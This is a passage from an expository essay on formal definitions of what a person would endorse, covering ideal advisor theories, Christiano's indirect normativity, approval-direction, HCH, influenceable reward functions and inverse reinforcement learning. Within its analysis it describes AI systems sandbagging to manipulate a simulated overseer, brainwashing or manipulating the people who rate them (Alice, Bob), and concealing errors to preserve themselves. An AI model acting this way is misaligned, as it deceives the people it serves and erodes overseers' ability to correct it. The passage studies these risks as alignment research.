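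Gwern reconstructs the argument as a series of choices. If the advisor does not live a life, she may miss what only experience can reveal. If she lives the possible lives one after another, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her judgements come from many different standpoints and may conflict. Gwern's main reply is that the argument requires an advisor who never errs, a standard that agents following any other moral theory would also fail. A commenter on the survey instead accepts the conflict, suggesting that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps the two lives are incomparable.

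Connie Rosati raised a related problem about personality, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper. Someone might choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. An ordinary person has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life from the inside. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character from which to prefer one. Rosati also doubts that the advice would matter to the person advised. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, but the woman may lack that sympathy and not care what a more sympathetic self wants for her.

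Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests requiring the advisor to know everything this person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati's further objection that these accounts identify a person with her current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to become. He counts her personal ideals among those motives, so if the woman wishes she were kinder, the advice of a kinder self has some authority for her.

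Norlin's lower requirement would be enough for Ana's subscriptions, where an hour with her bank statements and course timetable covers most of what matters. It would be much less adequate for a plan that changed what sort of people Ana and her family became. Evaluating such a plan requires comparing very different lives, and Sobel's and Rosati's objections are hardest to answer for those comparisons.

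### Many idealisations, and no privileged one

Even if all these difficulties have answers, someone still has to choose among the idealisations, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that every way of choosing runs into trouble. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. His improved self is an egoist if full information includes reading the novel, but remains an altruist if the novel counts as brainwashing, even though the facts about the novel and its effects are the same in both cases.

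One could choose a method of reflection without consulting the altruist's attitudes, by requiring only full information. But full information does not determine how to balance principles against judgements, or how much weight empathy should have. Relying on his present attitudes respects his own view of good reflection, but he may be torn about that too, and this approach makes it impossible for him to be wrong about which method is best. The remaining option is to use whatever method his improved self would choose, which is circular. This test is also too easy to satisfy, since a process that turned him into an egoist could well leave him approving of that process.

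Carlsmith allows that the choice of method may often not matter. Most reasonable methods may lead to similar results, and even where they differ, they may all rule some things out. For example, none of Ana's plausible improved selves wants her to spend her savings on bricks and eat them. In other cases, he thinks, a person has to decide which of her hypothetical selves to trust, and that decision partly creates her values. If he is right, anyone who wrote a single method into the definition would be making a choice that is hers to make.

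Armstrong, in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, finds a similar circle in the rule for when to stop. A person seeking reflective equilibrium stops when she no longer has any urge to change her views, so in his words "the morality judges itself". Her original values influence where she ends up, but they are not part of the test for whether she has finished. A mistake can therefore end reflection early and leave a result that looks stable. For example, someone trying to reconcile the preservation of cultures with individual freedom has a much easier task if she drops one of the two values, and nothing in the process is likely to bring it back.

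Armstrong's suggestions include staying close to the starting point and identifying what bad stopping points have in common in order to avoid them. A commenter proposed that resolving a conflict should never make a person's morality simpler, which would stop her from discarding a value for convenience. Another pointed out that someone who gives up separate moral rules for different races also ends up with a simpler morality, and that looks like progress. Distinguishing the two kinds of simplification requires a moral judgement, which the stopping rule was supposed to replace.

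### The same arguments in a different order

Railton's account works only if the order in which a person learns things doesn't matter. He hopes to work out what a fully informed person would want by adding up the effects of many small changes in belief, and he admits that this rests on "a big 'if'". In an invented example, Ana is deciding whether to let the assistant renew and cancel subscriptions without asking her. Argument A is that she has wasted whole evenings on such decisions and they never mattered to her. Argument B is that people who hand over small decisions gradually lose track of what they care about.

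Ana's score starts at 0. She endorses the plan if her score is above 0 and rejects it if her score is below 0. On its own, argument A adds 2 and argument B subtracts 2. Once she leans one way, an argument for the other side counts only half as much.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | +2 | +1 | She endorses the plan |
| B, then A | −2 | −1 | She rejects the plan |

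Both versions of Ana have heard all the arguments. If each goes over the two again in the same order as before, they move further apart, to +2 and −2.

One response is that halving an argument's weight is a bias that an improved Ana would not have. When the evidence is about facts, someone who updates her probabilities by Bayes' theorem avoids such effects, because she reaches the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. But Ana's discount might be reasonable. If A has convinced her that these decisions don't matter to her, she has some reason to discount B, which assumes that they do. No rule like Bayes' theorem determines how much of the discount is reasonable, and removing all of it would leave her at 0, with no verdict.

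Another answer is to average over the orders. The average of +1 and −1 is also 0. But suppose someone presents B as two separate points worth −1 each. If A comes first, Ana ends at +1. If both points come first, she ends at −1. If A comes between them, she goes to −1, back to 0, and then to −1. These three cases are equally common, so the average is −⅓ and the plan fails. If A is divided in two instead, the average is +⅓ and the plan passes. The content of the arguments is the same throughout, so averaging gives a definite answer only after someone has decided what counts as one argument.

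A stricter test would count the plan as endorsed only if Ana endorses it whatever order the arguments come in. This protects her from plans she would endorse only in some orders, and her firmest convictions would presumably pass. But ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, and rejection in any one of them excludes a plan, so the test is probably too narrow. If leaving things as they are also fails the test, the assistant may have no endorsed option.

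The last answer is to accept that there is no fact about whether Ana would endorse the plan. Many useful concepts, such as "bald", have unclear cases, and Railton accepts that several alternatives may be equally good for someone. A formal definition could therefore return "endorsed", "rejected" or "undetermined". This seems the most honest treatment of the example, though the assistant still needs a rule for undetermined cases. Explaining the arguments to Ana and doing what she then says would not work as that rule, because an assistant that wanted freedom to act as it chose could get it by starting with A.

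### Whether reflection has limits like those on calculation

Turing's analysis relied on limits that every human computer has, such as how much she can take in at a glance. A machine can copy her because of these limits. Firth and Railton remove the corresponding limits from their improved judges, who can take in every relevant fact. An analysis of endorsement modeled on Turing's would have to begin with someone closer to the person Norlin suggests, who knows only what she is capable of knowing.

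Ana can attend to only a few considerations at a time, and she forgets things and has to write some of them down. These limits restrict how she reflects, but they don't determine what she ought to conclude. The human computer follows a method that determines her next step, whereas nothing Ana has written down determines how much B should count when she hears it after accepting A. A complete table of her responses to every sequence of arguments would include both the order that ends in endorsement and the order that ends in rejection, but nothing in it would identify either one as what she would endorse.

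Reflection should arguably meet some conditions. Sobel gives a good reason to require an accurate picture of the options, and circular preferences are hard to defend. These two conditions rule out a good deal, including Lonnie's milk, but they allow all three ways of breaking Ana's circle and both orders of her arguments. None of the accounts adds a condition that everyone who reflects must meet and that would decide between these. A designer can still get an exact definition by specifying a starting point, an order and a stopping rule. Critics could check the assumptions behind Turing's definition against what people can do with pencils, but to challenge the designer's choices they would have to argue about how Ana should reflect.

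## Formal definitions that consult an idealised or later version of the person

Several AI researchers have written definitions that specify how a person should reflect and when she should stop. They describe a process in which some version of the person reflects, and define her values as whatever the process produces. Such a definition can be exact even if nobody ever learns the result, just as "the digit of π in place 10¹⁰⁰" refers to a particular digit that nobody has calculated. Bostrom calls this approach "indirect normativity". Like ideal advisor theories, it relies on an improved version of the person, but the improvements are mostly practical, such as more time, better computers or copies of herself to consult.

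### A simulated person with vast computing power

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a goal precisely. As far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

The definition starts with a record of one person's behaviour. Suppose Ana spends a few weeks in a room with a screen and a keyboard, while researchers record everything the screen displays and every key she presses. The definition selects the simplest computer program that would have responded exactly as she did, where simplest usually means shortest. For example, the shortest program that prints the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 for a million terms is probably one that squares each whole number. It is far shorter than a list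 of the terms, and it also determines what comes next. If the record of Ana is long enough, a program that works like her mind should be shorter than a transcript, and it would also determine how she responds to screens she never saw.

The next step is to place this simulated Ana in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing power and as much time as she needs. The process produces a single number, which the real AI tries to maximise. The simulated Ana has to define this number by a calculation that describes the AI's world, so that the number depends on what the AI does.

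The AI only has to estimate what number the simulation would produce. It can do this without anyone running the simulation, just as a mathematician can establish facts about a program without running it. For instance, an AI that understood the definition could guess that killing Ana's family would make the number low. One commenter worried that the AI might still use up the universe's resources to improve its estimate.

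Every step here is mathematical, but someone still has to judge whether the simplest program really is Ana and whether she would think well in that environment. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described how the program could be something else. If the laws of physics are short enough, a program that simulates the whole universe and then points to Ana might be shorter than one that describes her mind directly. The definition would then select a universe, and it would need another rule for moving Ana from her old life into the new environment. The shortest program might also contain a powerful agent that is simulating Ana. That agent could reproduce everything in a record of a few weeks and change her answers only after the record ends, so the record could not expose it.

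The forum post *human minds are fragile* argues that a slightly inaccurate model of Ana might have very different values, because small physical changes to a brain, such as damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, can greatly alter a person's moral judgements. Christiano replied in the comments that this sensitivity makes the task easier, because a faulty model would make bad predictions and the observations would quickly rule it out. That seems right for errors that would show up within a few weeks at a keyboard, but it is less reassuring about errors that would appear only after centuries of thought.

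Christiano doubted that such long reflection was safe. Someone who thinks for a very long time in an artificial setting might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced (correctly, in this case) that her world is a simulation. Her conclusions would still count as her values under the definition.

Wei Dai, another contributor to these discussions, thought the AI might influence what the simulated person decides, even though she exists only in a calculation and no message could pass between them. She has vast computing power and good reason to predict how the AI will behave under each goal she might give it. If she foresees that it would do nothing useful under a demanding goal, she may settle for an easier one. An AI that understands the definition could therefore adopt a policy of being useless under demanding goals to get her to choose an easy one.

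The reply was that the simulated person should take no input and should not simulate the AI, so that the AI's decisions cannot affect her. Others in the discussion expected her to want to model the AI eventually, once she knew how to do so safely, because that might help her choose a better goal. The reply may work if she is careful enough, but then the goal's safety depends on her judging correctly when she is ready to model the AI, which the formal definition does not guarantee.

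### A chain of future selves

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, contains a later version. The report is mainly about getting an AI to reveal what it knows when people cannot check for themselves. An appendix describes how to build a utility function from the AI's answers, assuming this problem has been solved for plain questions, such as whether the person on a security camera is the real Ana or an impostor.

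Ana can judge what happens to her in the next 24 hours, but not what would be good in a thousand years. The process therefore starts with the real Ana, who compares the futures her AI is considering, using its honest answers about them. In one future she eats and sleeps normally, and in another she misses a meal because the AI locked the wrong door. She chooses the person she would most like to hand her decisions to, usually a version of herself from tomorrow, and here she would presumably choose the version from the first future. That person chooses a successor in the same way, and so on through a long chain. The AI then picks an action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

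Christiano later gave Wei Dai two reasons for the change. First, an AI clever enough to gain power might still be unable to reason about the abstract calculation in the 2012 version, a concern Wei Dai had raised at the time. Second, the 2012 version consulted a person in circumstances unlike any real person's, which might lead them to different conclusions. The new version consults people who live in the real world under the protection of their AI.

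The definition is less exact as a result, and the report describes it as not fully precise. For example, when the future is uncertain, Ana chooses among probability distributions over successors, and someone has to decide how to combine those successors' judgements. The proposal also assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy, that people are content for AI systems mostly to wait while people work out what they want, and that everyone in the chain is basically reasonable.

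Small errors can accumulate along the chain. If each daily handover had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going irreparably wrong, the chance of getting through a thousand of them would be about 37%. *Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts this kind of risk as essentially unavoidable, because people already take it in ordinary life, where today's choices affect who they will be tomorrow. That is a fair defence of the process as a way to live, but a weaker defence of using the last person's opinion to define what Ana endorses now.

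The AI also looks after the people it consults, so it has many opportunities to influence them. The report describes a hypothetical ten-second advert, chosen so skilfully that five years later the viewer decides to devote her time to making paperclips. She can't detect anything wrong in how she reached that decision. In a simplified version, Ana could see any one of 100 adverts and has no reason to prefer one to another. Ninety-nine wouldn't change her values, and one would have this effect. If she sees that one, her later self approves of the paperclips. But if the AI averages over all 100 later selves, who seemed equally trustworthy beforehand, the paperclips get almost no support. The AI can therefore discount the manipulation without anyone recognising it.

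The same averaging can give the wrong answer. Suppose people can think properly only in air of roughly the usual composition, and most other mixtures would slowly drive them mad without obvious symptoms. Ana would then stay sane in only a few of 100 possible atmospheres, and averaging across them would treat madness as the correct result of her reflection. The report's remedy is to give more weight to conditions like those in which humans evolved. This is sensible, but it again requires someone to judge which conditions are good for reflection.

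As another safeguard, the report separates the person who evaluates a future from the people living in it, so that making the inhabitants easy to please would not improve the future's score. Wei Dai asked how the AI would get useful advice about the present from a last person who was busy with her own life. Christiano answered that the AI would ideally ask each person only what she wants for her own future, and would go back and consider a different course of action if it turned out that it could not provide this. He conceded that someone in the chain who realises an earlier step was a mistake might keep quiet, because reporting it could lead the AI to choose a future in which she never exists. He did not know how to handle that.

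### Rating actions instead of futures

A less ambitious definition avoids asking anyone to judge the whole future. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano compares two functions:

U(*w*) = how good I would judge the world *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection

U′(*a*) = how good I would judge the action *a* to be, after an idealised process of reflection

An AI that uses the second function is "approval-directed". Given a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, it estimates the rating its overseer would give each action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this rating V(*a*) in *Abstract approval-direction* and points out that a formal definition of V needs formal definitions of "the operator" (the overseer) and "upon reflection". One version he suggests is what the overseer would say after a few hours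 at his desk under normal conditions.

The two functions can recommend different moves in chess. Suppose the overseer, Hugh, is a competent club player, and his AI finds a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate fifteen moves later. If Hugh rates outcomes, he only needs to recognise that he has won. An AI that gives the sacrifice a 95% chance of winning, and a quiet pawn move a 60% chance, will sacrifice the queen. If Hugh rates actions, he has to assess the sacrifice. After a few hours he still sees only a lost queen, so he rates it 0.1 and the pawn move 0.7. The AI predicts both ratings and moves the pawn, although it gives the sacrifice a better chance of winning. Christiano accepts this drawback. An approval-directed agent makes a decision only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer.

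Hugh could avoid the problem by approving of whatever the AI recommends. This is reasonable in chess, where he knows how often the AI wins, but it would be much riskier for a plan whose results he could not judge for decades.

Hugh could also reflect with more help. According to *Abstract approval-direction*, the overseer needs to know everything the AI knows in order to guide it, but nothing more. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the AI can tell only that it is more likely to be in box A. If Hugh considers the same evidence for at least as long as the AI does, he will favour box A too, without having to find out where the diamond is. Judging an entire future would require far more, perhaps wisdom that nobody yet has. Needing to know only what the AI knows is an advantage, but it depends on whether AI assistants could explain to Hugh everything a more capable system knows,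 which Christiano treats as an open question.

The AI's choice also depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. In another of Christiano's examples, the AI thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the AI drives across. If Hugh instead considers a needless detour only slightly worse than crossing a sound bridge and rates it 0.995, the detour's expected rating rises to just over 0.995. Crossing still has 0.99, so the AI takes the detour. Hugh ranks the two actions the same way under both systems, whether or not the bridge is sound. A formal definition would therefore have to specify what the ratings mean as well as who gives them.

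Relying on Hugh's limited judgement also has benefits. An AI might learn his preferences more accurately by taking apart his brain, but it can easily predict that he would object. If he rates carelessly, the AI will probably be mediocre rather than hostile. But an AI that learns from real ratings might find an action whose mere description distorts his judgement. *Abstract approval-direction* notes that some safety researchers regard this as a fatal flaw.

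Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, reassessed approval-direction in 2026. He considers it worth rescuing, but rejects the training methods Christiano hoped to use because he does not think they would work very well. Following Abram Demski, he contrasts two agents. The first tries to maximise the approval it will eventually receive, so it has a reason to brainwash the person who gives that approval. The second judges its plans by whether the person as she is now would approve of them, and she would hate a plan to brainwash her. No human could inspect millions of plans, so the second agent needs a learned stand-in for her, which may turn out to differ from the real person. The stand-in would also be unable to assess a plan based on scientific concepts she has never heard of.

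Byrnes thinks human pride works somewhat like the second agent. A man might take pride in his honesty because a friend he admires values it. He would love the friend's praise but would be ashamed to win it by a lie, even one he was sure would succeed. This is decent evidence that a mind can care about approval without trying to produce it by any available means, but not that the approval the man imagines is what his friend would give after long thought. A commenter pointed out that nothing corrects this imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Byrnes says he does not yet know whether his analogy leads to a safe design.

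### A person who consults copies of herself

"Upon reflection" is the least exact part of V. *Humans consulting HCH*, posted by Christiano as paulfchristiano, offers a way to make it precise. In it, a person has a machine that answers questions exactly as she would if she had the machine. She can therefore consult a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and in 2016 considered it the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement, despite plenty of problems.

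The definition takes a person and a question. Write H(*Q*, *M*) for the answer she gives to question *Q* when she can consult a machine *M*. Then:

HCH(*Q*) = H(*Q*, HCH)

HCH is defined in terms of itself, so a comment on the post builds it up in levels. At level 0, the person answers alone. At level *n*, she can consult level *n* − 1. HCH is the limit of this sequence.

Suppose Ana wants to know whether her assistant should cancel unused subscriptions without asking her, and each copy who can ask questions asks two. With two levels of copies below her, the consultation might go like this:

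| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Should the assistant cancel unused subscriptions without asking me? | No, it should show me a list. |
| 1 | How much more would I save than if it showed me a list? | About £10 a month. |
| 0 | What do the unused subscriptions cost? | £60 a month. |
| 0 | How much of that would I cancel if I saw a list? | About £50 a month. |
| 1 | What could go wrong? | I could lose something I need and find out too late. |
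| 0 | Which of these might I need this year? | The newspaper, for its archive. |
| 0 | Would I notice that it was gone? | Probably not until I needed it. |

Each copy has Ana's memories but knows nothing about the discussion beyond the question she receives, so the questions about money must include the bank statements. This small tree has seven consultations. With twenty levels below the top, it would have 2,097,151. If each took an hour, they would add up to about 239 years of thought. HCH uses many copies of an ordinary person, each thinking briefly, instead of one person who thinks for centuries and may change in strange ways.

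The output is the answer at the top, but it is not always well defined. If Ana passes a question on to her copy and repeats the reply, any answer satisfies the equation, and only the level-by-level construction selects one, namely whatever she says at level 0. If she distrusts her copies so much that she always contradicts them, the answers alternate between yes and no from one level to the next and never reach a limit. A sensible person would avoid both habits, but the equation does not exclude people who have them.

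Christiano assumes that the person is suitably prudent and wise. She should be careful with answers that might mislead her, because a persuasive error at the lowest level could reach the final answer. But the more guarded she is, the less the system can do, and he was unsure whether a prudent person could make it both highly capable and faithful to her judgement. The process also works only if hard questions can be broken into parts that she can handle in one sitting. Some questions about values may not divide in this way. Deciding whether to have children, for example, may require one person to consider her whole life at once.

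HCH also fixes the order in which Ana considers arguments, but only by letting her choose the questions. That order can determine whether she endorses a plan, so her enlightened judgement, as HCH defines it, may depend on which question she happens to think of first.

### Approval by the person she becomes

The simulated Ana and the copies in HCH exist only in the definition. Kanwal and Tran rely on someone real, the person who has lived through the events. In symbols, their condition of reflective endorsement is

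D(τ; θ_T) < ε

where τ is the course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is her dissatisfaction by those preferences, and ε is the tolerance. D is high if she thinks that some readily available change would have made things better.

The formula leaves open how to measure the dissatisfaction, which past events count as changeable, and how to combine a person's momentary wants with her goals and deeper values. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge these gaps and note that the result also depends on the time *T*. Cancelling Ana's subscriptions could therefore pass on Monday, fail on Thursday and pass again months later.

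A harder problem is that the AI helps to form the preferences used to judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her worries. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and endorsing what the assistant did. Her final dissatisfaction is close to zero, so the assistant passes the test, although the earlier Alice might have been horrified.

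Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the AI with her expected preferences under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. The gap has to stay small at every moment and in total. But their formula compares averages, so it can miss large changes. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Alice's concern for health would stay at 0.5 without the assistant. With it, she has an even chance of becoming obsessed with health, at 1, or giving up on it, at 0. Her expected concern is still 0.5, so the gap is zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran note that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if someone is already heading towards addiction or violence.

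Carroll and colleagues analyse the general problem with a model in which the AI's actions can change how a person evaluates those actions. In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. In his original state he rates being shown them at −100. Once converted, he rates it at 100. If the AI shows them to him at three successive steps, the total depends on which version of Bob does the rating:

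| Whose preferences count | Ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100, −100, −100 | −300 |
| Bob at each moment | −100, 100, 100 | 100 |
| Bob at the end | 100, 100, 100 | 300 |

If the final Bob decides, converting him is worthwhile even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues say this objective gives the AI "carte blanche" for influence, because it ignores the earlier Bob. If Bob's rating at each moment counts, the AI must first recover the initial loss, so converting him becomes worthwhile only from the third step.

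Judging by Bob's original preferences protects him from conversion, and the same approach stopped Ana's assistant from gaining anything by persuading her that only money matters. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, the AI will try to keep him one, even if he later starts to change his mind. The AI may also change people in ways they come to hate. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then rate every further step at −10.

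Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this kind. One evaluates events by the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, which rules out the AI helping her to improve them. Another counts only one privileged set of preferences, such as those of an idealised Ana, and someone still has to justify the choice of idealisation. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight either encourages influence that people might object to or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

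The most cautious objective, which they propose themselves, allows an AI to act only in ways that every version of the person it could bring about would consider at least as good as doing nothing. A tutor could change a student's tastes if both the earlier and the later student approved. But the original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, so the AI may not show him any, and inaction is the only policy allowed in his case. The rule resembles counting a plan as endorsed only if Ana would endorse it regardless of the order in which she heard the arguments, and it is probably too narrow for the same reason. Kanwal and Tran object that a rule that so often recommends doing nothing makes alignment trivial.

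The Bob example also raises a doubt about every rule that uses only a person's ratings and how the AI's actions change them. Carroll and colleagues observe that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the AI encourages Bob to practise the violin. He hates it at first and rates each session at −100, then grows to love it and rates each one at 100. Many people would think the AI had done him a favour. A rule that uses only this information must treat the violin and the conspiracy theories alike, so if one change is good for Bob and the other is not, the rule is wrong about one of them. To tell them apart, a definition would need more information, such as whether the AI deceived him, and a standard for which ways of changing a person are acceptable.

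## Formal definitions that infer values from a person's behaviour or brain

Ana's values affect what she does, so a definition could specify how to infer them from her choices instead of relying on a verdict from some version of her. Some researchers would also use information about how her brain works. Such definitions don't need to specify a process of reflection, but they must specify how values produce behaviour, including how people fail to do what they value.

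### Choices as evidence about a hidden reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a person's reward function from what she does. A reward function gives each action or situation a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards, such as 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing, and the system finds behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the inverse method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

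People are not perfectly consistent, so many methods assume that they choose better options more often without always choosing the best:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × R(*a*))

Here P(*a*) is the probability of choosing action *a*, R(*a*) is its reward, and exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each action's exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all the actions gives its probability. β measures how reliably the person chooses higher rewards. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the action with the highest reward. When an action has later consequences, R(*a*) has to include the rewards likely to follow from it.

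Suppose Ana can walk home or take the bus. If the reward for walking is 1 higher and β is 1, the odds that she walks are *e* to 1, or about 73%. If the gap is only 0.5 but β is 2, the chance is the same, because it depends only on the product of the gap and β. However many journeys her assistant records, it can't determine from them whether she has the stronger preference and chooses less carefully, or has a preference half as strong and chooses more carefully.

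The assistant can still learn whether Ana prefers walking or the bus. Suppose it knows that β is 1 and starts with even odds between a gap of 1 in favour of walking and a gap of 1 in favour of the bus. Each walk multiplies the odds for walking by *e*, and each bus ride divides them by *e*. After seven walks and three bus rides, the odds for walking are *e*⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. The unknown scale of her rewards matters only if the assistant also chooses for someone else, such as her brother, because halving all her rewards would halve her influence on their joint decisions.

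Under this definition, Ana values whatever she tends to do, whether or not she would endorse it. The definition therefore relies on the assumption that her mistakes are random.

In an assistance game, a machine learns a person's values by interacting with her. Both act, and both are scored by her reward function, which only she knows. Suppose an assistant assigns a 60% probability to cancelling Ana's gym membership being worth 10 to her and a 40% probability to it being worth −10. Cancelling without asking has an expected value of 2. If the assistant asks first and Ana always judges correctly, the expected value is 6, because she will stop it whenever cancelling would be bad. If she judges wrongly a fraction *q* of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10*q*. Asking is therefore better if she is wrong less than 40% of the time, and an assistant that estimates a higher error rate will cancel without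 asking.

This gives a machine a reason to accept correction. *The Specification Trap* (2025) acknowledges this but objects that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether they have one at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people have one. Endorsement enters only through Ana's answers, each of which is an approval given at the time. The approach depends mainly on the assumption that her answers and actions are reliable enough evidence of her reward function.

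### Which ambiguities matter

Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which differences between reward functions remain unresolved for various kinds of data. They call an ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result in use. For example, adding 5 points whenever Ana enters the park and subtracting 5 when she leaves makes no route home better or worse (ignoring any discount for later rewards), so an assistant that learned this reward function would still recommend the right route.

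Other ambiguities do harm when circumstances change. Suppose Ana's bus is late half the time. A punctual bus has a reward of 10 for her, a late one 0, and walking 4, so the bus averages 5. A reward function that gives 0 for a punctual bus and 10 for a late one has the same average, so it predicts the same choices. If the service gets worse and only one bus in five is punctual, the correct average falls to 2 and Ana should walk. Under the other reward function, the average rises to 8, so an assistant that had learned it would still recommend the bus.

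Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can disagree as much as possible in a new environment, however small the change. Watching Ana under varied conditions would help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, observations from two sufficiently different environments determine the rewards up to a constant.

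The frequency of random mistakes can also show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Someone who never errs always picks the better of two options, whether it is slightly or vastly better. Under the noisy-choice formula with β at 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time if the gap in value is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. Skalse and colleagues note that inferring strength of preference this way depends heavily on people making mistakes in just the way the formula describes.

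People probably don't follow the formula. Skalse and Abate asked how far a person can depart from it before the inferred rewards become wrong. If the learner has to rank all possible courses of behaviour correctly, it can tolerate a wrong value of β but no other error. If it only has to find the best behaviour, it can tolerate much more, as long as the best action in each situation is also the one the person takes most often. That is often true, but not always. Ana pays for her gym every month and hardly ever goes, so if paying is a mistake, the action she takes most often is not the best one.

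The formula also leaves out people who are still learning how to get what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a learner that observes someone improving with practice. They prove guarantees for some settings and show that no guarantee is possible in others.

### Telling values from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair, consisting of a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns her rewards into behaviour, so it includes her skills, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the behaviour. Here are four explanations of why Ana keeps paying for the gym:

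| Planner | Reward for keeping the gym | Reward for cancelling | What would be better for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Keeping it |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Cancelling it |
| Indifferent: keeps the gym whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | No difference |
| Forgetful: takes the higher reward only when reminded | 0 | 1 | Cancelling it |

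All four explanations fit Ana's behaviour. A friend of hers might suggest the forgetful one, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct the rational, anti-rational and indifferent ones for any behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. For instance, if Ana cancels her gym membership once someone reminds her, a rational planner still fits, with a reward function that favours keeping the membership in months without a reminder and cancelling it in months with one.

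Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual advice when many fit the same data, does not rule out the rational, anti-rational or indifferent explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the rewards gives the behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. All three explanations need little more than that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The rational one, for example, only has to add "reward whatever she does, and take the highest reward".

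A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each of the person's many biases is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose Ana's behaviour takes a million bits to describe, the indifferent explanation adds 100 and the realistic one adds 1,000. A rule that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would then favour the indifferent one by 2⁹⁰⁰ to 1.

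Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about realistic explanations as a conjecture. They support it partly by pointing out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. They also show, without relying on the conjecture, that if a realistic explanation fits, reversing both its planner and its reward function gives one that fits equally well. The reversed explanation is almost exactly as simple in any reasonable programming language, because it only adds two minus signs. So even if realistic explanations turned out to be short, we could not use simplicity to distinguish Ana's values from their opposites.

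Values can still be inferred, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions that observation can't supply. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of them, because they constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree.

The main disagreement is over how much a learner has to assume. When Armstrong posted an informal version of the result, a commenter replied that a few obvious assumptions might be enough. The commenter had used a knife to make a sandwich that morning and could have used it for self-harm but didn't, which seemed reason enough to discard the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. Armstrong answered that any particular explanation is easy to exclude, but that a vast number remain and nobody has stated the necessary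 assumptions in enough detail. Another participant argued that if people's actions are unwittingly making a dystopia more likely, a learner that assumes they do better than chance would conclude that they want one.

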